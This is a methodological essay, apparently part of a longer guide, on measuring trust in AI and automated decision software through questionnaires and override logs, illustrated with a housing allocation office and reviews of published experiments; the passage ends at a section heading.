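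### Do the scales measure different things?

People can like using a system without trusting it. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to spend about 15 minutes with a system that helps researchers write literature reviews. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its usability 3.78 on average, but their trust in its summaries "without additional human checking" averaged only 3.02. The trust figure comes from a single question, which Islam and colleagues admit was ambiguous. The system already required users to approve its work at several points, so some people may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond those.

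People answering a questionnaire sometimes don't make all the distinctions that its designers make. For *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), researchers wrote 14 statements about five aspects of trust: competence, benevolence, integrity, warmth and transparency. In the pilot, the answers formed three groups, perhaps because respondents did not distinguish all five aspects.

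The most important dispute is whether distrust is just low trust. Jian and colleagues thought so because their participants' ratings of the two were almost perfectly opposed, with a correlation of about −0.95. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024). Each person watched a video of a chatbot, which either answered simple questions correctly or made absurd mistakes, and a video of an automated car, which either drove safely or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Everyone saw one system perform well and the other perform badly.

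This time the correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70. A model that treated trust and distrust as separate attitudes fitted the answers better than a model that treated them as one, although one of its three main measures of fit was still outside the recommended range. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against combining all 12 answers into a single score.

Their advice matters for the housing manager, whose staff mostly gave answers near the middle. If *T* is an officer's average on the seven trust statements and *D* is her average on the five distrust statements, her single score is:

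score = [7*T* + 5(8 − *D*)] / 12

Very different officers can get much the same score.

| Officer | Trust (*T*) | Distrust (*D*) | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the software for routine cases and watches it closely on difficult ones | 6 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Started on Monday and has no opinion yet | 2 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Finds it fairly good and slightly worrying | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The manager might also be wrong to find a score near 4 disappointing. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot that made no mistakes got an average trust rating of 4.57 out of 7, and the car that drove safely got 4.10. But Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* that Jian and colleagues' scale skews answers towards the positive end. A score of 4.3 means little by itself, so comparing scores from the same form is better, for example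 before and after a software update.

### Agreeing with whatever the form contains

Some people tend to agree with any statement, perhaps because agreeing takes less thought than looking for an objection. If every statement on the form praises the software, someone who habitually adds a point to each answer will make her average a full point too high. On Jian and colleagues' scale, the same habit would raise the combined score by only (7 − 5)/12, or 0.17 points, because the seven positive statements and five negative ones nearly cancel out. But if the evaluator scores trust and distrust separately, both scores rise by a point.

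This habit is also a rival explanation for the finding that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of positive and negative wording might have produced the two groups of answers. To see how, suppose that trust and distrust really are exact opposites. Let *t* be a person's trust, measured from the average, and let *a* be her tendency to give high numbers. Her trust rating is then *t* + *a*, and her distrust rating is −*t* + *a*. If the two quantities are unrelated and have variances *V*ₜ and *V*ₐ, the correlation between the ratings is:

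*r* = −(*V*ₜ − *V*ₐ) / (*V*ₜ + *V*ₐ)

If respondents have no habit of agreeing, *r* is −1. If *V*ₐ is 18% of *V*ₜ, *r* is about −0.7, the value Scharowski and colleagues found.

They also argue that trust and distrust are two attitudes because positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), while negative feelings correlated more strongly with distrust (0.46) than with trust (−0.32). But the same pattern would appear if respondents tended to give high numbers, since that raises all four correlations. It is still sensible to report trust and distrust separately, because the evaluator can always combine them later.

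An evaluator can check for this habit by including statements that contradict each other and counting the people who agree with both, but the result can be hard to interpret. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a national survey in China, included one statement about the competence of automated technology and another, scored in reverse, about being wary of it. Answers to the two were barely related. Some people may have agreed with both out of habit, but someone can also sincerely believe that machines are competent and that it is wise to be careful with them. Scharowski and colleagues used a clearer test for careless answers, with two items that included instructions to choose a particular number.

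The answer options can have a similar effect. Islam and colleagues asked how much time people expected to save, but every option was a saving, so nobody could answer "none". When other questions allowed unfavorable answers, 28.6% said the system was only as efficient as their usual methods or less efficient.

### Pleasing the manager, or hiding from her

Officers who know that their manager chose the software may rate it more highly than they would when talking to a friend. Participants in an experiment may do the same for a researcher who seems proud of her robot. This bias usually raises the score, but its direction depends on what people think others want to hear. In an office where most of the staff are campaigning against the software, an officer who likes it might keep quiet. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) similarly suggests that people who turn to AI for emotional support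 might exaggerate how much they use it because it seems normal, or play it down because they are embarrassed.

To estimate how much staff tailor their answers to influence the outcome, an evaluator could randomly split them into two halves and give each half a different introduction to the same form. One introduction could say that the answers will help improve the software, and the other that they will help decide whether to renew the contract; both can be true. If the two halves give very different ratings, the staff are answering partly to influence the outcome.

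Even an officer who has no wish to please anyone may worry about being identified and facing consequences for an honest answer. Leaving names off the form may not reassure her, because if a team of twelve has to give their age, sex and length of service, the manager can probably work out who wrote what. Worried staff are likely to give favourable answers or stay near the middle, so their scores will be both too high and too similar. The evaluator can leave out the personal questions, have an outside organisation collect the forms, and publish no results for small groups.

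For a particularly sensitive question, she can use a technique called randomised response. Suppose she wants to know how many officers have confirmed an allocation they thought was wrong. Each officer tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" regardless of the truth, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the evaluator can still estimate the true share, *p*, from the share who answered "yes", *y*:

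*y* = 0.5 + 0.5*p*, so *p* = 2*y* − 1

If 68 of 100 officers answer "yes", the estimate is 36%. Protecting the officers' privacy makes the estimate much less precise, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The procedure also works only if officers trust it enough to follow it.

### People who don't answer

A survey will make the software look more popular than it was if the officers who hated it don't answer. Some may have moved to another department before the survey, and others may have stopped filling in forms because nothing changed after the last one. A survey can also make the software look less popular than it was, since people with a grievance are sometimes the keenest to reply.

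Suppose 40 officers have used the software over the past year. Of these, 24 return the form, and 18 of them (75%) want to keep the software. If none of the 16 who didn't reply want to keep it, the true share is 18/40, or 45%. If all of them do, it is 34/40, or 85%. The manager can report that 75% of those who replied want to keep the software, but she can't claim that most of the officers who used it do.

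She could narrow this range by contacting the officers who left. She could also compare the override rates of people who replied and people who didn't, since the log covers both. Similar rates would be mildly reassuring, although officers can have the same override rate for different reasons.

### Judging by one's own result, or by last week

An applicant who gets a flat will probably think better of the software than one who doesn't, even if it applied the same rules to both. When homes are scarce, most applicants are disappointed, and average satisfaction may depend more on the number of homes than on how well the software chooses between households.

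Suppose that successful applicants rate the process 4.5 out of 5 and unsuccessful ones rate it 2.5. If one applicant in ten gets a flat, the average is 2.7. If a new estate opens and three in ten get a flat, the average rises to 3.1, although the software hasn't changed. An evaluator should therefore report the two groups' ratings separately.

An evaluator could also ask people before they know their result. *Skin-Deep Bias* measured trust and acceptance after the interview but before telling participants the decision, which was always a rejection. After telling them, it asked whether they thought their ethnicity or gender had affected how the AI treated them. The earlier answers could not reflect disappointment with the decision. But people can't judge whether a decision was fair before they receive it, so evaluators may need to ask at both points.

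Officers see hundreds of results and remember the recent ones better, so those results, good or bad, influence their survey scores more than earlier ones. If the software works properly until December and then recommends three absurd placements in a week, an officer who fills in the annual survey that Friday may be thinking mainly of those three.

Asking questions more often would help. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly while people rode in a simulated automated car. Answering 12 questions after every few cases would be tiresome for a housing officer, and McGrath and colleagues warn that it might also change how people work with the system. They developed a three-question version for repeated use and found that it predicted people's intentions to rely on AI much as the full scale did. The evaluator could also ask about cases picked at random from the officer's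 whole year.

### Two answers from the same form

Evaluators often want to know why people trust a system, so they look for other answers that correlate with high trust. But answers on the same form tend to correlate even when one doesn't explain the other. An officer in a good mood may rate both the software's usefulness and its honesty highly, while someone who dislikes computers may rate both low.

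Suppose that 30% of the variation in each of two ratings comes from such a general attitude, and that the rest of the variation in one is unrelated to the rest in the other. The ratings will have a correlation of 0.30, even though neither opinion affects the other. Islam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between trust in unchecked summaries and expected time savings, and suggest that a general attitude towards AI might explain it. Nobody in the study had completed a full review, so the expected savings were guesses.

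This problem is most likely to affect findings like those of McGrath and colleagues. After reading about a system, participants rated how much they trusted it and then whether they would follow its recommendation. Factors other than trust explained 35% of the variation in these intentions for the car, 42% for the phone-plan assistant and 64% for the medical app. Adding trust raised the figures to 77%, 73% and 88%. Some of that increase may be due to people giving similar numbers to similar questions a minute apart.

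The effect of the system's performance is much less likely to come from people's moods or answering habits. McGrath and colleagues randomly assigned people to read about a good system or a bad one, so moods and habits should have been about the same in both groups. Average trust in the phone-plan assistant was 5.03 out of 7 when it had worked well and 3.38 when it hadn't.

An evaluator who can't randomise could ask the two sets of questions a few weeks apart, or take one of the measures from another source. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* measured even "actual system use" by asking people to rate how much they used AI, and recommends checking such answers against usage logs.

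### Two experiments on who should allocate tasks

Two experiments asked people how they felt about allocating tasks between themselves and a robot. In one, they preferred to leave the allocation to the robot, but in the other they were happiest when they did it themselves.

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, had 24 people build a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. Each team had to fetch, inspect and assemble eight kits of parts, but the robot could only fetch. Each participant tried three arrangements in varying order: allocating everyone's tasks, choosing only their own and leaving the rest to the robot, and letting the robot allocate everything.

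Planning took an average of 315 seconds when participants allocated all the tasks, 108 seconds when they chose only their own, and 30 seconds when the robot did the planning. One participant complained that "planning for three agents was a headache". Assembly was also quickest when the robot allocated the tasks, at 520 seconds, compared with 564 when the robot and participant shared the decision and 582 when the participant decided alone. Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it did all the allocating, and least willing when they did it themselves.

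Participants' desire to please the researchers is unlikely to explain this result, because Gombolay and colleagues had expected people to like partial control best and no control least.

The other experiment took place online, and its 151 participants only imagined the work. They read that they made lollipops in a sweet factory and had a new robot to help them. The job had eight steps, seven of which the robot could do. A third of the participants decided who would do what, and the rest read that either the robot or the management had decided. All the participants then learned that the day's output was 10,000 lollipops.

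People who allocated the tasks themselves were more satisfied with the process, the resulting division of work and even the output. Their average satisfaction with the output, 10,000 lollipops, was 0.6 points higher than in the group where the robot decided and 0.8 points higher than in the group where management did. Satisfaction did not clearly differ between the robot and management groups, but about 40% of the robot group thought the company had made the decision.

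| | Lego experiment | Sweet factory experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24, who each tried all three arrangements | 151, who each read about one |
| Work | Real building with a real robot | Imagined |
| What allocating tasks cost them | Up to about five minutes of planning, and slower assembly | A few clicks |
| Main question | Would you work with the robot again? | How satisfied are you with the process, the division of work and the output? |
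| Most favourable answers | When the robot allocated the tasks | When the participant did |

The two results are compatible. Someone can enjoy choosing her own tasks when it is easy and harmless, and still want to hand over the choice when it takes five minutes and slows everyone down. The experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each difference matters. To find out, researchers would have to vary the effort of allocating tasks while keeping the work and the questions the same.

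The choice of questions affects what an evaluator concludes. Gombolay and colleagues had participants rate 21 statements after each round and found differences between the arrangements on nine of them. These included statements about the robot's intelligence, the team's performance and working with the robot again, but not those about whether the robot was trustworthy or whether it and the participant trusted each other. An evaluator who had used only the trust statements would have found no clear preference for any arrangement, although a small difference could easily go unnoticed with so few participants.

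The answers also depended on who seemed to be in charge. In a second experiment, Gombolay and colleagues replaced the robot with a person who pretended to plan the work with pen and paper, while the same algorithm actually made the plan. Participants were again more satisfied with the team's performance and speed when this person allocated all the tasks. But they no longer showed a clear preference about the conditions under which they would work with their co-leader again.

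Housing officers may tell their manager that they would like more say in allocations, then want the software back after a month of ranking forty households by hand for every flat. The manager should therefore ask them after they have tried the arrangement, with separate questions about how they liked making the decisions, what they think of the results and whether they want to continue.

Neither experiment tested the usual arrangement in a housing office, where the software recommends and a person can override it. Some of Gombolay and colleagues' participants suggested this arrangement, with the robot assigning the tasks and people able to change them if they felt bored or overwhelmed.

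### People with nothing to override

An override rate covers only people who can change a decision. A household that the software assigns to a hostel room cannot override that decision, and neither can a rejected job applicant. In most allocation systems, the people affected by decisions far outnumber the staff.

Some of what applicants do is recorded, such as refusing an offer or lodging an appeal. But a family with nowhere to sleep tonight will take the room whatever they think of the software, and many people don't know they can appeal. Finding out whether applicants consider the allocation fair therefore means asking them. Surveying staff can't replace asking applicants, because an officer who uses the software every day is in a very different position from an applicant who encounters it once. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues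 (2026) argue that trust in AI varies between systems, people and contexts.

Among participants in the sweet factory experiment who had no say in the allocation, the most satisfied with the process were those who trusted the decision-maker and thought the criteria were appropriate. Together, these two ratings explained 48% of the variation in satisfaction, though that figure may be too high because all the answers came from one form. An evaluator could therefore tell applicants which facts the software considers and ask whether those are the right ones. Applicants can answer before they know whether they have a flat, and their answers may reveal that the software ignores something important, such as how far their children would have to travel to school.

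## How closely override rates and questionnaire answers agree

If housing officers answer a questionnaire and can also override recommendations, an evaluator can check whether the officers who report the most trust override the least. In most studies that measured both, people who reported more trust followed advice only slightly more often.

Most of these studies examine decisions other than allocation, and they usually measure how often people follow advice rather than how often they override it. If every departure from the advice counts as an override, only the sign of the correlation changes, so a correlation of 0.25 between trust and following advice becomes −0.25 between trust and overriding it.

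*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies of trust and reliance, which it calls dependence, and reports that the average correlation across people was quite low. An earlier version of the review, in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), gives an average of 0.15, with individual correlations from −0.23 to 0.71. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.15 means that the more trusting of two people is also the more reliant about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

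The average is based on a mixed set of 25 correlations, 11 of them from two papers. The highest, 0.71, came from a group of six people, and another group of six in the same paper had a correlation of −0.16. Patton also notes that one paper gave a figure for its significant correlation but not for its non-significant one, which may have skewed the average slightly.

Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. When it became more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as much as reliance did. This comparison uses standardised effects, which divide a change by the usual spread of scores. Suppose officers' trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and their match rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If better software raises the average rating by 0.8 points and the average match rate by 4 percentage points, the effects are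 0.8 and 0.4. A manager who watched only the override rate would underestimate how much her staff's opinion had improved. But random error also adds to the spread, so reliance may seem to change less partly because researchers measure it less precisely.

### An experiment on support for students

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to a real allocation decision. They asked 300 people online to imagine working in a university's student support office, which could give extra support to students at risk of dropping out. Each person saw the grades, family background and tuition payments of the same 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out.

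Software gave a prediction for each of 15 students, and four of the predictions were wrong. The researchers had chosen the errors in advance, because a real model would have been right more than 95% of the time and participants would have had little reason to disagree with it. About half the participants saw the prediction immediately, and the others used a two-step workflow. Within each group, about half also saw which three facts about the student best supported the prediction. Participants found out how many decisions they had got right only after they had rated their trust in the software.

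The 298 people who finished gave an average trust rating of 3.22 out of 5. They followed 73% of the predictions, and those in the two-step group switched in 35% of their disagreements. Trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the match rate and the switch rate.

Spillner and colleagues point out that the 73% match rate partly reflects cases where participants' first decisions already matched the predictions. The averages suggest that this happened in about 59% of cases, in which participants could match the prediction without trusting it. These cases can't fully explain the weak correlation between the match rate and trust, because the switch rate excludes them and its correlation with trust was no higher.

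People in the two-step workflow, who decided first and then saw the prediction, were more likely to accept wrong predictions than people in the one-step workflow, although earlier research had suggested that deciding first makes people less likely to accept bad advice. Their odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 61%. The workflow had no general effect on trust. Among people who saw explanations, average trust was 3.34 with two steps and 3.09 with one. Among those who did not, it was 3.20 with two steps and 3.25 with one.

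People who thought they knew the subject well reported more trust but did not follow the predictions more often. All participants made their decisions in an imaginary office, where no student's support was at stake.

### Why some studies find almost nothing and others a strong link

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators on a computer simulation. In each of four five-minute sessions, the aviators performed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation. Before the first session, they answered six questions about their general readiness to trust automation (trait trust). After every session, they rated their trust in this particular system (state trust) on Jian and colleagues' 12-statement scale.

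Neither kind of trust predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, whether they turned it on unprompted, or whether they turned it on when a message suggested it. But a sample of 17 people is too small to rule out a modest relationship. Even if it showed a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.48 to 0.48, so the aviators' results are compatible with the correlation of 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found.

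Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found much higher correlations in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. In their second experiment, 56 psychology students steered a ship on a screen to avoid collisions, while an imperfect aid advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. The correlation between trust and following the advice was 0.59 among students who also saw how confident the aid was, and 0.67 among those who did not. In an earlier experiment with 72 students, the correlation was 0.45, which is already included in Patton's average.

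Students in the ship experiments saw a score after each of 40 scenarios, so they could learn how good the advice was. That experience could shape both their opinion of the aid and their use of it. Participants in the student support experiment had no such feedback. The questionnaire for the ship experiments may also have strengthened the link between opinion and use, because it asked people whether they had followed the advice as well as whether they had trusted it. Someone who remembers following most of the advice may conclude that she trusted it.

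Chance could also explain some of the difference. The table includes *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists in which trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.24. The intervals are approximate, and those for the second ship experiment assume 28 students in each group.

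| Study | Participants | Correlation of trust with following advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | 298 | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* | About 224 | 0.24 | 0.11 to 0.36 |
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | 72 | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
| Second experiment, confidence shown | About 28 | 0.59 | 0.28 to 0.79 |
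| Second experiment, confidence hidden | About 28 | 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.83 |

The two larger studies agree closely. Chance probably doesn't explain why the correlations in the ship experiments are higher, since all three are well above 0.25, but their exact size is uncertain. Pharmer and colleagues call the relationship relatively weak because more than half of the variation in following advice was unrelated to trust.

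### Trust after one decision and behaviour on the next

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports the highest correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95. In the study, 60 people answered science questions and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. A simulated AI advised participants on 30 problems in a two-step workflow. After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

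The researchers took every case in which a participant's first decision differed from the AI's, grouped these cases by the trust rating the participant had given after the previous problem, and calculated how often participants switched in each group. They switched more often after giving higher ratings. Doctors, for example, accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

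These correlations describe averages for groups of decisions, so they aren't comparable with the 0.25 in the student support experiment. Suppose that people give each trust rating from 0 to 10 equally often, and that the chance of switching rises steadily from 20% at a rating of 0 to 60% at a rating of 10. The 11 switch rates lie on a straight line, so their correlation with trust is 1. But at every rating, some people switch and others keep their own answer, so the correlation across individual decisions is only 0.26.

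So trust can clearly affect average behaviour and still be a poor guide to what someone will do in a particular case. Trust was also hard to estimate from the record of earlier problems. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods, such as using the AI's accuracy in the last five problems, but the estimates correlated with people's trust ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51.

### Comparing people, or comparing one person at different times

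Srinivasan and Thomason's groups also mixed differences between people with changes in one person over time. A high rating might come from someone who always trusts the AI, or from a sceptic it had just impressed. The two kinds of difference can relate to overriding in quite different ways, as in this invented example of two housing officers before and after a bad software update.

| | Trust (out of 7) | Override rate |
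|---|---|---|
| Senior officer, before | 6 | 8% |
| Senior officer, after | 5 | 10% |
| New officer, before | 4 | 3% |
| New officer, after | 3 | 5% |

Each officer overrides the software more when she trusts it less. But the senior officer trusts it more and overrides it more than her new colleague does, perhaps because nobody questions her decisions. An evaluator who surveyed both officers once would find that higher trust is associated with more overriding, which is the opposite of how each officer behaves over time.

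*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) found one of the clearest links between trust and behaviour by comparing the same people in two conditions. It put 40 people in a simulated automated car, first in good weather and then in heavy rain, with the car swerving slightly and part of their payment supposedly at risk. Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 out of 7. Takeovers of the controls, which are equivalent to overrides, rose from an average of 1.3 to 3.3 per drive. Drivers also spent less time watching videos and more time watching the road.

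Everyone drove in good weather first, so the order could have affected the results, although Ebinger and colleagues argue that practice usually makes people trust automation more. The averages also don't show whether the drivers who lost the most trust were the ones who took over most often.

Trust and behaviour do not always change together. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked 80 people to judge whether images contained more blue or more orange, with help from an automated aid. The aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the others. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

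Trust stayed about the same in both groups, but the switch rate rose by about two percentage points per step when the aid was improving and fell by about three when it was getting worse. The difference between these trends was clear, though neither trend was clear by itself. The colours were so evenly balanced that people may not have noticed the aid's accuracy changing. An accurate aid disagrees mostly with people who have made a mistake, and those people may already have been unsure of their answers. They could therefore switch more often without trusting the aid more.

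This result is the opposite of the pattern in Patton and Wickens's review, where trust changed more than reliance. One experiment isn't enough to overturn a review, but this result suggests that the pattern depends on whether people can see how well the system is doing.

Combining different groups can also produce a misleading correlation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with help from an AI system that gave one of two kinds of explanation or none. Across all participants, trust and following the AI had a correlation of 0.425, but the correlations reported within each of the three groups were negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35).

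This is possible if the group with the most trust also followed the AI most, while the more trusting people within each group followed it less. But the groups would have to differ greatly. The explanations would have to account for roughly 55% of the variation in both trust and reliance if they affected the two equally. An error in the figures seems at least as likely, so they are weak evidence in either direction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same coefficients but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust, so anyone averaging results across papers could easily count these twice.

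### General questions and specific acts

Questionnaires are usually about a system as a whole, while an override concerns one case. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression and reliance as something people decide case by case. An officer who rates the software 6 out of 7 might still override a third of its recommendations for families with disabled children, because she knows it handles those cases badly.

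The aviators made this kind of distinction between tasks. In 68 opportunities for each task, they turned on the automation unprompted 59 times for managing resources and 51 times for tracking a target, but 25 times for communications and 24 times for monitoring the system. A single trust score for each session could not predict these differences.

More specific questions seem to predict behaviour better. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* tested several questionnaires on the same 146 people, all of whom had initially disagreed with an AI's advice about a medical case.

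| Questionnaire | Correlation with following the AI's advice |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI-generated health advice | 0.35 |
| Trust in automated systems | 0.24 |
| General propensity to trust | 0.07 |

The correlation falls as the questions become less specific. The confidence intervals overlap, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the comparison is useful because the participants and the behaviour were the same each time. A manager who wants to predict overrides should therefore ask about the software's recommendations for a particular kind of household before asking about technology in general.

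Trust questionnaires also tend to leave out how much people trust themselves. Two officers may both rate the software 5 out of 7, even though one thinks she is an excellent judge of applicants and the other is in her first week. The new officer has more reason to follow a recommendation that surprises her. Patton found that people in a simulated warehouse used automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves. Self-confidence may account for some of the variation that trust does not explain.

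### How unreliable measures weaken a correlation

Two measures can also have a low correlation because one or both contain a lot of random error. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, they don't make the scores vary together any more or less, but they do make each set of scores more spread out. Since a correlation divides the shared variation by the two spreads, it gets smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

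If the true correlation is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.4 for the override rate, the evaluator will see a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.34. With the same reliabilities, a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.57.

An officer's override rate could easily have a reliability as low as 0.4. Suppose that officers' long-run override rates average 6%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If each officer has handled only 40 cases, chance adds a standard deviation of about 3.75 points. The reliability is then 3² / (3² + 3.75²), or 0.39. With 400 cases each, the reliability would be 0.86, and the same true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.50.

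Each choice is also a crude measure of trust. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) notes that when people can only accept or reject advice, their choice doesn't show whether their trust was very high or moderate. For example, an officer who is barely persuaded and one who is certain both click "confirm".

Even a reliable questionnaire may not correlate with behaviour if the behaviour is measured poorly. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people answered ten questions about trust in AI, and their answers were fairly consistent (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Their total scores did not correlate with how closely they followed a face recognition system's advice. But the researchers calculated adherence from how much each person's accuracy improved with the system's help.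 That figure combines the measurement errors in two accuracy scores, and it would make someone who followed bad advice look as if she had ignored it.

The formula corrects only for random error. If a tedious form discourages staff from overriding decisions, keeping longer logs would not remove that effect. Staff might also rate the manager's software more favorably than they actually view it, even on a more consistent questionnaire.

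### Different things, or noisy measures of the same thing?

Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are different constructs. They note that researchers often expect two measures of the same thing to correlate above 0.7, or at least above 0.5, but they found a correlation of only 0.25. However, that comparison doesn't allow for random error, and their match rates must have contained a good deal of it.

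Each match rate came from only 15 decisions. If every participant had been 73% likely to follow each prediction, luck alone would have given the match rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 12.5 points, so much of the difference between participants could have been luck. This calculation puts the match rate's reliability at only about 0.17. The true reliability was probably higher, because some predictions were easier to accept than others, which leaves less room for luck.

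If the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8 and the match rate had a reliability of 0.17, the observed correlation of 0.25 implies a true correlation of about 0.68. With a match-rate reliability of 0.3, the true correlation would be about 0.51. Both are much higher than 0.25, so trust and behaviour were probably more closely related than the published figure suggests.

But random error probably can't explain the whole gap. For the true correlation to be 1, the match rate would need a reliability of about 0.08, less than half the pessimistic estimate. The true correlation gets close to 1 only if the pessimistic estimate is right and the uncorrected correlation is really 0.35, the top of its confidence interval.

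Experiments in which only one measure changes are better evidence that the two capture different things. Random errors can hide a relationship between the measures across individuals, but they tend to cancel out in the average of a large group, so they are unlikely to change one average and not the other. The two-step workflow led people to accept more wrong predictions without generally raising their trust. In the colour experiment, people switched more often when the aid was more accurate, but their trust stayed about the same. The experiment measured trust with a single question, however, which may have missed a small change.

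People can also follow advice from a source they consider poor. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. A rating of 2.5 doesn't correspond to an exact percentage, but random error seems unlikely to explain why people followed most of the advice from an assistant they had rated so low. When participants received no feedback, their ratings still partly reflected how good the assistants were, while their reliance did not.

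The evidence therefore favours the view that trust and reliance are different but related, and that imprecise measurement makes them look less related than they are. The driving experiment fits this view too, since a large, obvious change in risk affected both.

Trust may also have more effect on how closely people check a system than on whether they override it. In Patton's review, people who trusted automation more spent less time looking at it, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average comes from only three correlations in two papers, one of which had six participants, but the pattern would make sense in a housing office. An officer who distrusts the software might read every file before deciding, find that most of the recommendations are right, and confirm them. Her override rate would be low, and the log would show her distrust only in the number of files she had opened.

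## Designing a study that uses both measures

The housing manager has an override rate of 6% and some lukewarm survey answers, but neither shows how many of the 1,000 recommendations her staff agree with. To find out, she has to ask officers about particular cases, including ones they accepted. The other parts of the study check or help explain their answers. An office with little time could do only the audit, after writing down its question and coding rules.

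### Fixing the question and the coding rules

Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers on trust in AI and found that researchers often did not build their definition of trust into their experiments, which can lead them to claim too much. The manager can avoid this by writing down her question before she collects any data. She might write, "In what share of this quarter's recommendations does the officer responsible think the recommended household was the right choice?" This takes almost no effort, and it stops her from later offering a good survey score as the answer.

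She also needs rules for reading the log. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, show how much these rules can matter. Their earlier study of prescribing alerts at the same hospital relied on the log and found an override rate of 61.9%. In the 2022 study, they read patients' records and counted reissued prescriptions as overrides, and the rate was 92.9%. Part of the increase may have come from their choice of alerts that doctors often overrode and from changes to the hospital's alert database. But of the 182 alerts in their sample that doctors appeared from the log to have accepted, at least 155 were overrides.

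Researchers should specify in the rules which step counts as acceptance. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors signed only about a third of the orders they placed using the alert's default.

Some systems don't keep the necessary data. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports that the hospital's software discarded a doctor's original order once she changed it, so the researchers had to redesign the data capture. Schechtman and colleagues recommend saving the algorithm's outputs along with descriptions of how staff used them. A housing office should save each recommendation as the officer saw it, because rerunning the software later might produce a different one.

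Before anyone codes the full log, two people should separately apply the coding rules to the same 50 cases. Where they disagree, the rules are probably vague. This check takes a day or two and has little effect on officers, unless they hear that changes made by telephone will now count as overrides. Some might then stop making those changes, or stop mentioning them.

### Asking for a decision before showing the recommendation

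In a random tenth of new cases, the software could hide its recommendation until the officer has chosen a household. The manager would then know how often officers' first choices differ from the recommendation and how often officers switch after seeing it. If choosing unaided takes ten extra minutes per case, 100 cases will add about 17 hours of staff time.

Deciding first can change how people treat the recommendation. In the student support experiment, it made them more likely to accept wrong predictions. The switch rate in these 100 cases may therefore not apply to the other 900. Comparing the final match rates of the two groups would show whether the extra step changed officers' decisions overall.

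Officers may also make different first decisions if they know someone will see those decisions. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could revise their first choice only when an AI disagreed with it. If worrying about their image made participants try harder at the start, they would disagree with the AI about a different set of cases. The researcher therefore chose a task in which extra effort made little difference. Effort matters more in housing decisions. An officer who expects her manager to see her first choice might take twenty minutes over a file she would normally read in five, or try to guess what the software will recommend.

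Hiding the recommendation altogether in some cases, as in the Wisconsin bail trial, is less intrusive because officers have no extra step to complete. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* did this for patients in its control group, logging their alerts without showing them to the doctor. But this method can't show whether any particular officer would have changed her mind.

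### Auditing accepted and overridden cases

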